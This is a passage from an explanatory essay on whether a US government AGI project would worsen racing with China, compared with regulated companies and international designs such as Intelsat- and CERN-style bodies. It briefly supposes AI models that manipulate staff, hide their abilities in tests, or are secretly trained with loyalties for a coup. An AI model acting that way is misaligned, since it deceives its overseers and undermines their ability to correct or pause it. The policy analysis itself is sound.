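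Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed a way for such an organisation to stop a training run. Any member of the technical staff who sees an imminent danger can order a halt. A designated colleague carries out the order, and has no contact with the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's expert board has the final say. The president can also order an immediate halt, again through the designated colleague, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks.

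Work would also stop by default at several checkpoints: before pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), after it, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems. Work would resume only if the technical team presented evidence that continuing was safe and a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to make a watertight safety case for very advanced models by the time the project could train them, so she thinks pauses are likely. If one company adopted this rule alone, a rival would probably overtake it.

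A government able to stop all the frontier work in the country could also speed it up, and a mistaken decision to continue would apply to all of that work. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that fear of adversaries might lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when its tests were inconclusive, and she intends the checkpoints to prevent that. There would also be fewer outside experts able to expose bad practice. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a very powerful project respect its checks and balances. Their best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

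### A project limited to pre-training

Davidson has suggested a design meant to keep the benefits of a single project while giving it much less power. The law would allow the project only to pre-train models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do the further training that this work required, including training AI agents to help with its research. More than five private companies would adapt its models, build products and compete to sell them, so the project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend the profits on lobbying.

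Under this design, no Western company could get ahead by pre-training a larger model with fewer precautions. The companies would still compete on price and quality, where rushing does less damage. Davidson accepts that more work is needed to show whether anyone could limit the project's power in this way. The design also does not address racing between countries.

Davidson's design also has a technical weakness. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which a pre-trained model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If the private companies could do unlimited amounts of this, they might race on reinforcement learning instead. The government would have to limit the computing power they used for it, and would then be regulating several companies as well as running a project. The project's own research agents could still start an intelligence explosion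 within the project, so the design would need something like Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints to guard against that.

### Agreements with other states

Unlike a company, the US government can promise China that the United States will leave its government alone, and can bind American developers to a treaty. Aschenbrenner would have Washington offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win the race. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He thinks China would agree because it would know that it had lost.

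He considers an earlier treaty fanciful. If a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to race ahead in secret and would expect the other to do the same. So the deal could make the world safer after the race, but it could not make the race less rushed, except perhaps by making defeat less frightening. Katzke and Futerman's model supports trying earlier, since in it restraint can be worthwhile even when trust is low.

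A government also doesn't have to run AI development to make such an agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. A single project might still make inspection easier, because the inspectors would have fewer sites to visit and the government would know what its developers were doing. But the secrecy that protected the weights from Chinese spies would also hinder Chinese inspectors. Hastings-Woodhouse wants her project to have a separate team that develops ways to verify an agreement, possibly including controls built into AI chips. That work would probably help even if the companies stayed private.

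### Is a national project inevitable?

If Aschenbrenner's prediction is right, many of these objections are much weaker. Comparing a government project with regulated companies would be of little use if the companies were going to merge anyway, and the useful questions would be when to start the project and how to organise it. Hadshar and Davidson don't think centralisation is certain, but they agree that if it were, it would be better to start shaping it early.

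One argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. High costs should reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI cost $100 billion and brought in $250 billion, two companies could each pay the full cost, split the revenue and make a profit. The leader also wouldn't have to gain a decisive advantage, because the government could require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, this would keep rivals about a year behind. The government will surely take an interest in AI for national security reasons, but it can use contracts and partnerships instead of a single project. Armies also depend on electricity and computers, and governments buy both without controlling the whole industry.

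Aschenbrenner's political predictions had not come true by May 2026. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coalition, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a project. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

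In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, brought together six professional forecasters and five policy experts. According to the *Washington Examiner*, they too were sceptical that the government could manage AI development directly, but saw a clear role for it in security. Laye goes further and says that the exercise ruled out a new Manhattan Project. He prefers a partnership like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. He is certain that, with the right coordination, such a partnership could within a year produce an AI that does ten years of AI research in one year. That would bring the dangerous stage closer without giving anyone the power to order a pause.

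The Trump administration has compared its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, to the Manhattan Project. In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, the historian Adam Tooze finds the comparison unhelpful because private businesses lead AI development and the administration strongly opposes the kind of government-funded science that built the bomb. Townhall reports that several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the mission, which is less than a quarter of one percent of the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend.

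## The case that a government project would worsen racing

Supporters of a government project think it could lengthen the American lead over China and then use that lead. Critics reply that Chinese leaders would respond to the project, and that American leaders would find it hard to stop once they had started.

### What a takeover would tell China

If the US government merged the American developers, Chinese officials would learn that people with access to unreleased models and secret intelligence thought AGI was worth seizing. Before the merger, they could dismiss much of what the companies claimed as advertising. They would also have reason to think that the United States wanted AGI as a weapon, since governments don't normally take over companies to improve commercial products.

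Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that copying the Manhattan Project could start the militarised race that the United States wants to avoid. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology that will most benefit whichever country applies it most widely, not a "wonder weapon". If they are right, a secret project would provoke China without giving the United States such a weapon.

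They also doubt that the United States would win. Training larger models takes data centres and electricity, and China is very good at building large infrastructure. In 2025 they pointed to China's plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and to annual growth in power generation five times that of the United States. American export controls limit China's access to the best chips, but Chinese developers can use more of the older ones and use each more efficiently. But China has these strengths whoever runs American AGI development, so they are an argument against a government project only if the project would lead Chinese leaders to make fuller use of them.

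Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought think a government project would probably intensify the race between the US and China, because China would speed up in response to the West centralising its development. They add that China might also try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Defenders of a project can reply that China may race anyway. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Chinese leaders will start a national project whatever Washington does. The chance that an American project would cause a Chinese one is then at most 20%, although it could still make a Chinese project that was already coming larger or earlier. The effect of the signal sent by an American project therefore depends on what Chinese leaders already intend.

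A government could also take control partially or quietly. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the United States is already doing this in stages. It starts with testing and reporting, then gains a say over who may use a model, and then brings developers into classified work with priority access to chips and power. Outright seizure becomes likely only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

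Small steps like these send a weaker signal than a merger, but Chinese officials may add them up. The Cairo Review's essay cites reports that America's National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to keep from China, the essay warns, Beijing will take every tie between a developer and the government as evidence of containment. Beijing may also see safety standards as a way to exclude Chinese companies. Secrecy might deepen these suspicions, since Chinese officials who discovered a hidden project would probably assume the worst about its purpose.

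### A goal that makes pausing harder

Hadshar and Davidson worry that a project built to beat China would struggle to pause, and this worry applies even if the project has a long lead. Suppose it were 18 months ahead when a test suggested that its newest model was hiding some of its abilities, and the director wanted to stop for six months. Congress would have funded the project because of China, so the director would have to explain why an ambiguous test result now mattered more. Anyone who wanted to continue could say that the true lead may be much shorter than 18 months, and intelligence reports would rarely be good enough to prove them wrong.

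A project can also outlive the reason for starting it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that the Manhattan Project was supposed to get the bomb before Hitler did. The work continued after it became obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, and Branwen thinks the project's leaders should have asked themselves at that point where they were heading.

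Defenders of a government project can answer that Congress could give an AGI project a different purpose. If work stopped by default at checkpoints, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, the people who wanted to continue would have to make their case. Private companies can't pause whenever they like either, because they have investors to satisfy.

But a right to pause is of little use if leaders don't want to pause. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes a government that considers safety an important goal. They think the Trump administration, which has announced that it seeks global AI dominance, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Checkpoints might restrain such a government for a while, but the government would also appoint the people who run them.

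### Secrecy and safety research

A project that kept its methods secret from China would also have to keep them from most of the people who might find faults in them. University researchers could not test its models, and other companies could not copy its safety techniques. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks and for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety. China could build superintelligence first, and if American researchers had solved an alignment problem but kept the solution secret, it would not help.

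Secrecy also makes it harder for either side to show that it is holding back. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise without learning how to attack that state. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence could meet both conditions, because the largest training sites look different from ordinary civilian AI and states could keep them apart from military computers. A secret project that trained its models and ran military operations in the same buildings would give up that advantage.

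Chessen and Martell raise a different concern about secrecy, that it would make Americans stop trusting AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. Losing that trust would hurt American industry, but it wouldn't clearly worsen the race. Public distrust might slow AI development, although voters can do little to slow a programme they know nothing about.

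Governments have sometimes been both secretive and careful. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think states could share alignment research in the same way, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing would also show that they wanted to avoid a race.

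This is a good reply to the claim that a secret project could never share safety work, but AI safety methods may be harder to share than warhead locks. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, while a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably could also make it a better weapon, so officials might refuse to share the most useful methods.

### From market share to national survival

A state may accept more danger to win a race for superintelligence than a company would to win a commercial race, because the company risks bankruptcy while the state may fear losing its independence. In the terms of Armstrong's model, the state's enmity is higher. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control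 of AI to avoid falling behind.

Some people in wartime programmes think differently. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman describe this as an extreme position, and a project set up to win would have little reason to appoint people who held it.

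Investors can end a commercial race by refusing to fund it, for instance if new models stop bringing in enough revenue. A government that believes its survival is at stake can keep funding the race even if no one buys the product.

Defenders of a government project can point out that the companies already talk about national rivalry. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* explains that talk of an arms race brings the companies government support and lets them present regulation as a threat to the nation. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier lobbies that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. By this reasoning, a government project might even help by removing the companies'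 commercial reason to exaggerate. But its managers would still have to defend their budget, and the easiest way would be to appeal to fear of China.

There is also a large gap between what American officials say about the race and what they do. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought it was in a contest for survival would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to win. Rendall and colleagues see the loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A national project would probably make it do so more consistently.

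### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman take the beliefs that make racing for superintelligence look necessary and argue that they also make it self-defeating. The argument has seven steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States know this, behave more or less rationally and care most about their own survival.
3. The advantage can be decisive only if AI improves very quickly and can defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states would have time to keep up or interfere.
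4. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore consider the project a threat to its existence, and would have reason to steal its results or attack it.
5. Rapid progress would leave little time to develop methods of control, so the state would be more likely to lose control of a system strong enough to defeat it.
6. Even a system that stayed under control would make a coup by the few people who commanded it much more likely.
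7. A state must get past all three dangers (war, loss of control and the loss of its political system) to benefit from winning. It should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, provided that it can trust its rival to hold back.

A state with an 80% chance of getting past each danger would have only a 51% chance of getting past all three. The figures are invented, but they show how quickly moderate risks add up.

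Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The state might hide its progress, but rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

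That last possibility is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to pause with a long lead. If Chinese leaders could see the lead and believed it would be decisive, they would have more reason to attack before the pause was over. His plan for tight security has a similar problem, because Chinese leaders may see force as their only option left if they can't keep up through spying.

A defender of a government project can avoid much of this argument by weakening its first step. If superintelligence would give the United States a large economic and military advantage but could not defeat China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have much less reason to start a war, while Americans would still have a reason to want to be first. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so a defender who replies this way gives up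 the most dramatic argument for a project and keeps a more modest one.

The second step also applies less widely than it seems to, because officials may believe in the military advantage without believing in the danger of losing control. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could lead them to underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control but also makes them less likely to start a preventive war. A government that believed in the military advantage but discounted the danger would want to race, and the argument gives no reason to think it would be wrong by its own standards.

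The conclusion also depends on trust between the rivals. It supports trying hard to reach a verifiable agreement before starting a project, but it doesn't show that the United States should hold back regardless of what China does.

### What winning would achieve

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern grants that the United States would probably win, since it is easy to win a race when only one side is running. But he asks "Then what?" about a scenario in which it gets AGI a year or two before China, and Chinese leaders respond by declaring a national emergency and starting their own project. They would know that AGI is possible and could copy or steal much of the method.

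He considers several options for the United States, including hacking Chinese AI programmes, seeking United Nations approval for air strikes, sharing its AGI with China, and simply enjoying a year of economic growth above 10%. He asks supporters of racing to say which one they have in mind and why a government would choose it over something easier. He adds that asking the AGIs to work out a plan would not help if the only plans that would succeed are ones the government is unwilling to carry out. He compares such plans to John von Neumann's idea of bombing Moscow, which might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but was never going to happen.

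Supporters have some answers, such as the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, has suggested using the American lead to build an international oversight system, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking first. Chinese leaders would then have to either accept American terms or be weak enough for the United States to disarm and overthrow them with acceptable losses.

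Another possible reply is that China might never catch up. Suppose AGI makes AI research ten times as fast. Before China reached AGI, an American project with a one-year lead would make as much progress as would previously have taken ten years. Without that speedup, the lead would be worth only one year of progress, and China could soon match whatever the Americans had.

Gwern's challenge is therefore hardest to answer if progress after AGI is slow. If progress is fast, the winner may have time to secure its position, but Katzke and Futerman expect that rivals would then consider an attack and developers would have the most trouble staying in control. Supporters of a government project need an answer for both cases, because they can't know how fast progress will be. A temporary lead might still be worth having if the winner used it to fix software vulnerabilities or publish better safety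 methods, though neither would require beating China by much.

### Thierer's market-liberal objection

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes nationalisation for four reasons, only one of which is directly about the race. He argues that government control would weaken the United States against its rivals, because American strength in technology comes from private investment and experimentation. He also argues that it would stifle competition at home, encourage political favouritism and threaten free speech. These last three could be good reasons to oppose nationalisation even if it made the race safer.

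His argument about rivals concerns who wins, and he wants American companies to move quickly. If he is right that a government project would be slow, that could reduce safety by shrinking the American lead and pushing both sides to take more risks, or improve it by giving China less reason to hurry. The worst result would be a poorly managed project with a frightening name, because it would alarm Chinese leaders without making the United States stronger.

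Thierer's point about favouritism bears indirectly on the race. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators responsible for an industry come to treat the interests of its existing companies as those of the public. An agency responsible for American AI might similarly come to defend the pace of its own programme. Thierer also notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Although this example comes from the steel industry, it shows how a government can use its influence over a company to keep work going when the owners would rather stop.

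### Which forms of control the arguments cover

Most of these arguments are much stronger against a secret project meant to defeat China than against other kinds of government control. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each one applies.

| Argument | Testing and licensing | Stakes and contracts | Open national project | Secret project to beat China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It signals that AGI is a weapon | Slightly | Mainly if the work is military | Partly | Strongly |
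| It is hard to pause | Slightly | Partly, since the state gains from growth | Depends on its official purpose | Strongly |
| Secrecy harms safety | Slightly, unless results stay secret | Mainly for classified work | Slightly | Strongly |
| National survival raises the stakes | Slightly | Partly | Partly | Strongly |
| A rival soon catches up | Same as for private companies | Same as for private companies | Same as for private companies | Same, if its security fails |

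Governments can also use their power in ways that slow their own side. Wang and Gewirtz describe in *State control* how China has stopped its companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips and restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers, while the American government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. None of these measures was mainly about safety.

The third column is closest to Chessen and Martell's proposal for a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. It would fund safety research and useful applications, and its diplomats would try to prevent escalation with China. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of American economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, so the two programmes differed in purpose and openness, not size. But Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, and Chessen and Martell still want the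 United States to lead the world in AI. An open programme would probably frighten Chinese leaders less, partly because they could see what it was doing, but it wouldn't remove their reasons to compete.

Gwern's challenge also applies to private companies, since an American company that reached AGI first would still have a Chinese competitor close behind. Most of the argument in "The Manhattan Trap" applies to them too, because Chinese leaders could fear a superintelligence whether Washington or OpenAI owned it. The agreement that Katzke and Futerman recommend would require some government control, since a state can't promise to hold back companies it has no power to stop.

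## Two alternatives: several regulated companies or an international project

The arguments so far mostly compare a free race between companies with a single national project. A government could also let several companies continue and require them all to follow the same safety rules, or develop AGI jointly with other states.

### Forethought's verdict on a single project

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought think a single Western project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. They find its effect on racing with China unclear. Their best guess is that such a project would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they are more confident that the question is open: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be."

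A project without competitors would have more chips and researchers than any one company, and no commercial reason to sell its best models, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. It would probably also be closer to the White House, since a president has time to get deeply involved in one project but not in five.

In the worst case, a few people could stage a coup after secretly training the project's models to obey them. If this happened at one of five companies with similar models, experts at the other four would have the skill to discover the secret loyalty and a reason to expose it. In a single project, most of those able to discover it would work for the people responsible. Congress could pass laws to limit the project's power, but Hadshar and Davidson think such limits would be easier to abandon than competition. A company loses customers if it stops selling good products, but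 a project that ignores a legal limit loses nothing unless someone enforces the law.

This objection is mostly separate from racing, but the two are connected because Chinese leaders might fear a project more if an American president could use it without answering to anyone.

Hadshar and Davidson name several ways they could be wrong. Regulation might fail to slow the companies, or China might have too few chips to respond to a merger. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept everything they say about coups and still prefer a merger, if it made such a catastrophe much less likely. Hadshar and Davidson think that how well a government designs either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

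### Common rules for several companies

Hadshar suggests requiring companies that train models above a computing threshold to test them, disclose information about them and protect them from theft. Beyond a certain level of risk, the companies might also need a licence. Licensing could include the power to block models, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in November 2026. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest requiring companies to get a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. That body could make all of them wait while one investigated a fault that the others might share. It would have a lot of power over the industry but no models of its own to use in a coup.

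Armstrong's model gives a rough idea of how much common rules could achieve. In the earlier example, competition with China alone would have allowed the leading American company a safety level of 0.5, but a close American rival reduced it to 0.2. If the government required both American companies to maintain a safety level of at least 0.5, the weaker one could no longer win by taking fewer precautions, and the leader could settle at 0.5. A merger that added no capability would have the same result, but it might frighten China.

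A stricter rule would be less useful to the United States, because the Chinese developer could then win by taking fewer precautions. American rules can remove the pressure that American companies put on each other, but competition from China still limits how careful they can be without losing. One measure on Hadshar's list that might help is requiring companies to use particular kinds of hardware if someone invents a way to verify how others are using their chips. The United States could then use the same hardware to support an agreement with China.

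### When competition makes products safer

Suppose a bank is choosing between two companies' AI agents to handle its payments. If one agent sometimes sends money to the wrong account, the bank bears the loss, so it will pay more for the reliable one. The company selling the reliable agent has a reason to find the other agent's fault and tell the bank about it. The other company then has to improve its agent or lose the business.

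This works because the bank cares about the fault, can find out about it and pays for the damage. The most serious dangers of AI often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be customers of the company that built it. A model that hides its aims may look exactly like a safe one until it is too late. Customers also have no influence over a dangerous model that the company uses only internally.

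Governments could help customers by testing models and publishing the results. Publishing how often each model deceives its testers, or how well each company protects its weights, would be safer than publishing capability scores, which could make the race worse, as in Armstrong's model. Even then, competition would probably do more to prevent everyday failures than catastrophes, and the rules would have to address the risks that remain.

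### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting foreigners invest in the companies they would otherwise race against. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. He would encourage rival powers to invest. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell.

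A state that owned part of the winning company would lose less by coming second. "Racing to the Precipice", which Bostrom co-wrote, calls this loss enmity. If owning shares reduced China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 even if capabilities stayed the same. Chinese officials and business leaders who had invested their own money would also have a personal reason to oppose sabotage.

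How well shareholding would work depends on why Chinese leaders fear an American victory. Dividends could compensate them for lost markets but not for military defeat. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own projects even if it had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect its property, because Washington might still refuse to export the best AI. He expects shareholding to make those projects a little smaller or less urgent. It might persuade a rival to leave the race if racing were clearly very dangerous, but the rival would then already have a strong reason to stop.

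Foreign investors might also have very little influence. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy Class A shares, with one vote each, while founders might receive Class C shares, with 1,000 votes each. Suppose the founders held 1% of the company in Class C shares and everyone else held Class A shares. A Chinese fund with 20% of the company, the limit Bostrom suggests for any one country, would have less than 2% of the votes. Washington could offer China shares with more votes in return for accepting safety rules, and Chinese leaders might value the votes more than the dividends.

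They would also have to believe that the United States would keep its promises. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving a group of governments keys to them. The centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending a signal, so a large majority could shut them down if the US government tried to seize the company. These guarantees seem more necessary after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic and Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of every large AI company.

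Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Several companies would still race each other, although investors could protect themselves by owning part of each. If there were only one, the government could refuse to license any others, and the company would be much like a national project with foreign shareholders.

He also warns that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, much as generals can't run a military campaign by issuing regulations. Officials might have to work inside the companies or monitor them continuously through an oversight board. A government involved that closely could more easily take them over completely, which would make its promises to foreign investors harder to believe.

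### A laboratory like CERN

CERN is the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Its founders set it up in 1954 and chose Switzerland to keep it neutral and accessible to many countries, according to Swissinfo. The researcher Gary Marcus proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to GCSP, a security institute in Geneva.

People now use the phrase for very different plans. Brundage notes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that some versions would consolidate AI development, while others would add to what the companies already do. A laboratory that replaced the companies could reduce racing, but one that worked alongside them would be another competitor if it trained frontier models.

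European plans are mostly of the latter kind. CFG's *CERN for AI* explains that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, put the idea at the centre of her plans to make Europe more competitive. The think tank wants the laboratory to welcome "like-minded" countries outside the European Union. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a similar proposal by the researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who hope to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. Such a laboratory might do useful safety research, but American and Chinese developers would not be obliged to slow down.

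Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described something closer to replacing the race with collaboration. When an interviewer at Davos asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, he said he thought he would. He also said he had always hoped that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

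*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments must reach a political agreement before scientists can usefully work together. It cites the protection of the ozone layer, where states signed the Vienna Convention, then the Montreal Protocol, and gradually strengthened the controls as experts reviewed them. The essay supports a joint AI project only if it is combined with a credible pause.

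An international AGI laboratory would also have to prevent the theft of its models, whereas CERN can share its physics with the world. Bostrom doubts that it could do this easily with staff from many countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. A laboratory limited to close allies could protect its models more easily, but it would leave out the states most likely to race against it.

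### What Intelsat did

Intelsat was an organisation of states that built the first global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend it as a model because satellites, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value.

The United States had the technology to build the network alone. But it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, and it expected to win more friends with a shared system that served poor countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would mainly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. The members signed interim terms in 1964, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

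Intelsat's interim terms gave the United States most of the votes, in exchange for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. Washington could accept this because the decisions it cared about most, such as what kind of satellites to use, came early. It might be less willing to accept a similar arrangement for AGI if it expected its advantage to keep growing.

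The United States created Intelsat partly to win the space race, so Intelsat did not end it. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations because they feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the country had little need for an international network. China has capable AI developers and strong economic and military reasons to want AGI, so an AGI project that excluded it would probably face a much more serious rival than Intelsat did.

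### MacAskill's plan for AGI

MacAskill applies the model to AGI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He says the details are almost certainly wrong, but the plan is concrete enough that readers can check who could slow the project down.

| | Intelsat's interim terms, 1964 | MacAskill's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | United States, European states, Canada, Japan, Australia | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany |
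| American votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some decisions after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who does the work | Private contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Separate projects by members | Not allowed | Need approval above 10^27 operations |
| Permanent terms | Negotiations from 1969 | Within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |

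The eight other founders would hold 15% of the shares between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy non-voting shares.

Under these rules the United States might have more voting power than its 52% share. If unsold shares carried no votes, it would begin with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. That is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so the only check on it would be the requirement that two-thirds of the founders also agree. MacAskill includes that requirement in his summary of the plan, but the attached draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

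Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and which company does the work, but not whether to start a larger training run. The project would have to follow a policy, approved by two-thirds of the votes, that links further development to safeguards. Within that policy, the United States could set the pace alone, and its allies could not outvote it if it wanted to go faster. They could influence the policy in advance and, as a last resort, use the kill switches that MacAskill wants in the data centres.

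MacAskill would also make the project's training runs three or ten times larger than otherwise. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that to gain a lead long enough for the project to stop and start. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate, a tenfold increase equals about a year of growth. Like a national project, the plan would speed up development now in order to slow it down later, but more countries would share the cost.

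Allies could persuade Washington to join an international project by offering money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chipmakers can't currently replace. Allies could also threaten to supply China instead, or to build their own AGI with fewer precautions. Those threats might help them in negotiations, but carrying them out would worsen the race between states.

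In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the note, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve less explosively than he feared, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would strengthen the case for several regulated companies.

### A monopoly backed by a ban

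CERN and Intelsat had no power to stop outsiders from competing. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, therefore proposes a joint project, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), combined with a global cap on the computing power that anyone else could use to train an AI system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides a draft of such a cap, based partly on the treaties that restrict nuclear and chemical weapons.

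States could also agree to a ban without a joint project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. This avoids the question of who controls the monopoly, since nobody would be building superintelligence during the halt. But each state would wonder who would move first when the halt ended.

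A fixed cap on computing power would become weaker as algorithms improved. If better algorithms made computing power three times as effective each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, then after two years a developer would need only 10^27 operations for work that had previously taken 9 × 10^27. The people running the agreement would have to keep lowering the cap and monitor smaller and smaller data centres. MacAskill's draft lets the project change its threshold for this reason.

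Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes two narrower ideas. One is to ban work outside the project only on the most dangerous abilities, especially AI that can do AI research, and to encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Companies might resist this less, and states would have less reason to race, but MacAskill is unsure whether developers could separate the abilities in practice. The other is an agreement that takes effect when AI passes certain thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to negotiate treaties. A month would use up little of a one-year lead, but it would give states very little time to agree on anything.

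### Would China join?

In MacAskill's plan, China could buy shares but could not be a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to allow it. Even if China bought all 23% of the shares available to later members, it could not block a two-thirds decision on its own. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Chinese leaders would still have to give up independent frontier development in return for a minority vote in an organisation dominated by the United States.

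Countries that stayed outside the project could remain "in good standing" if they did not attack members or train models above the threshold without permission. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI and a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with the project. This would be a serious penalty for a country without its own frontier AI, but it would matter much less to China, whose developers could replace at least some of what the country lost.

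A project led by the United Nations would have a better chance of including China, and MacAskill thinks it would be more legitimate. But he considers it less feasible, partly because disagreements in the Security Council could paralyse it. A worldwide ban would need China's participation from the start, since Chinese developers could otherwise continue alone. American and Chinese officials have begun talks on AI, but closing their own projects in favour of a joint one would be a much larger step. Bostrom points out that if both governments ever became willing to do that, China might also be willing to rely on an American company in which it held shares. He accepts that China might still prefer a government-run project.

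### Finding outside projects

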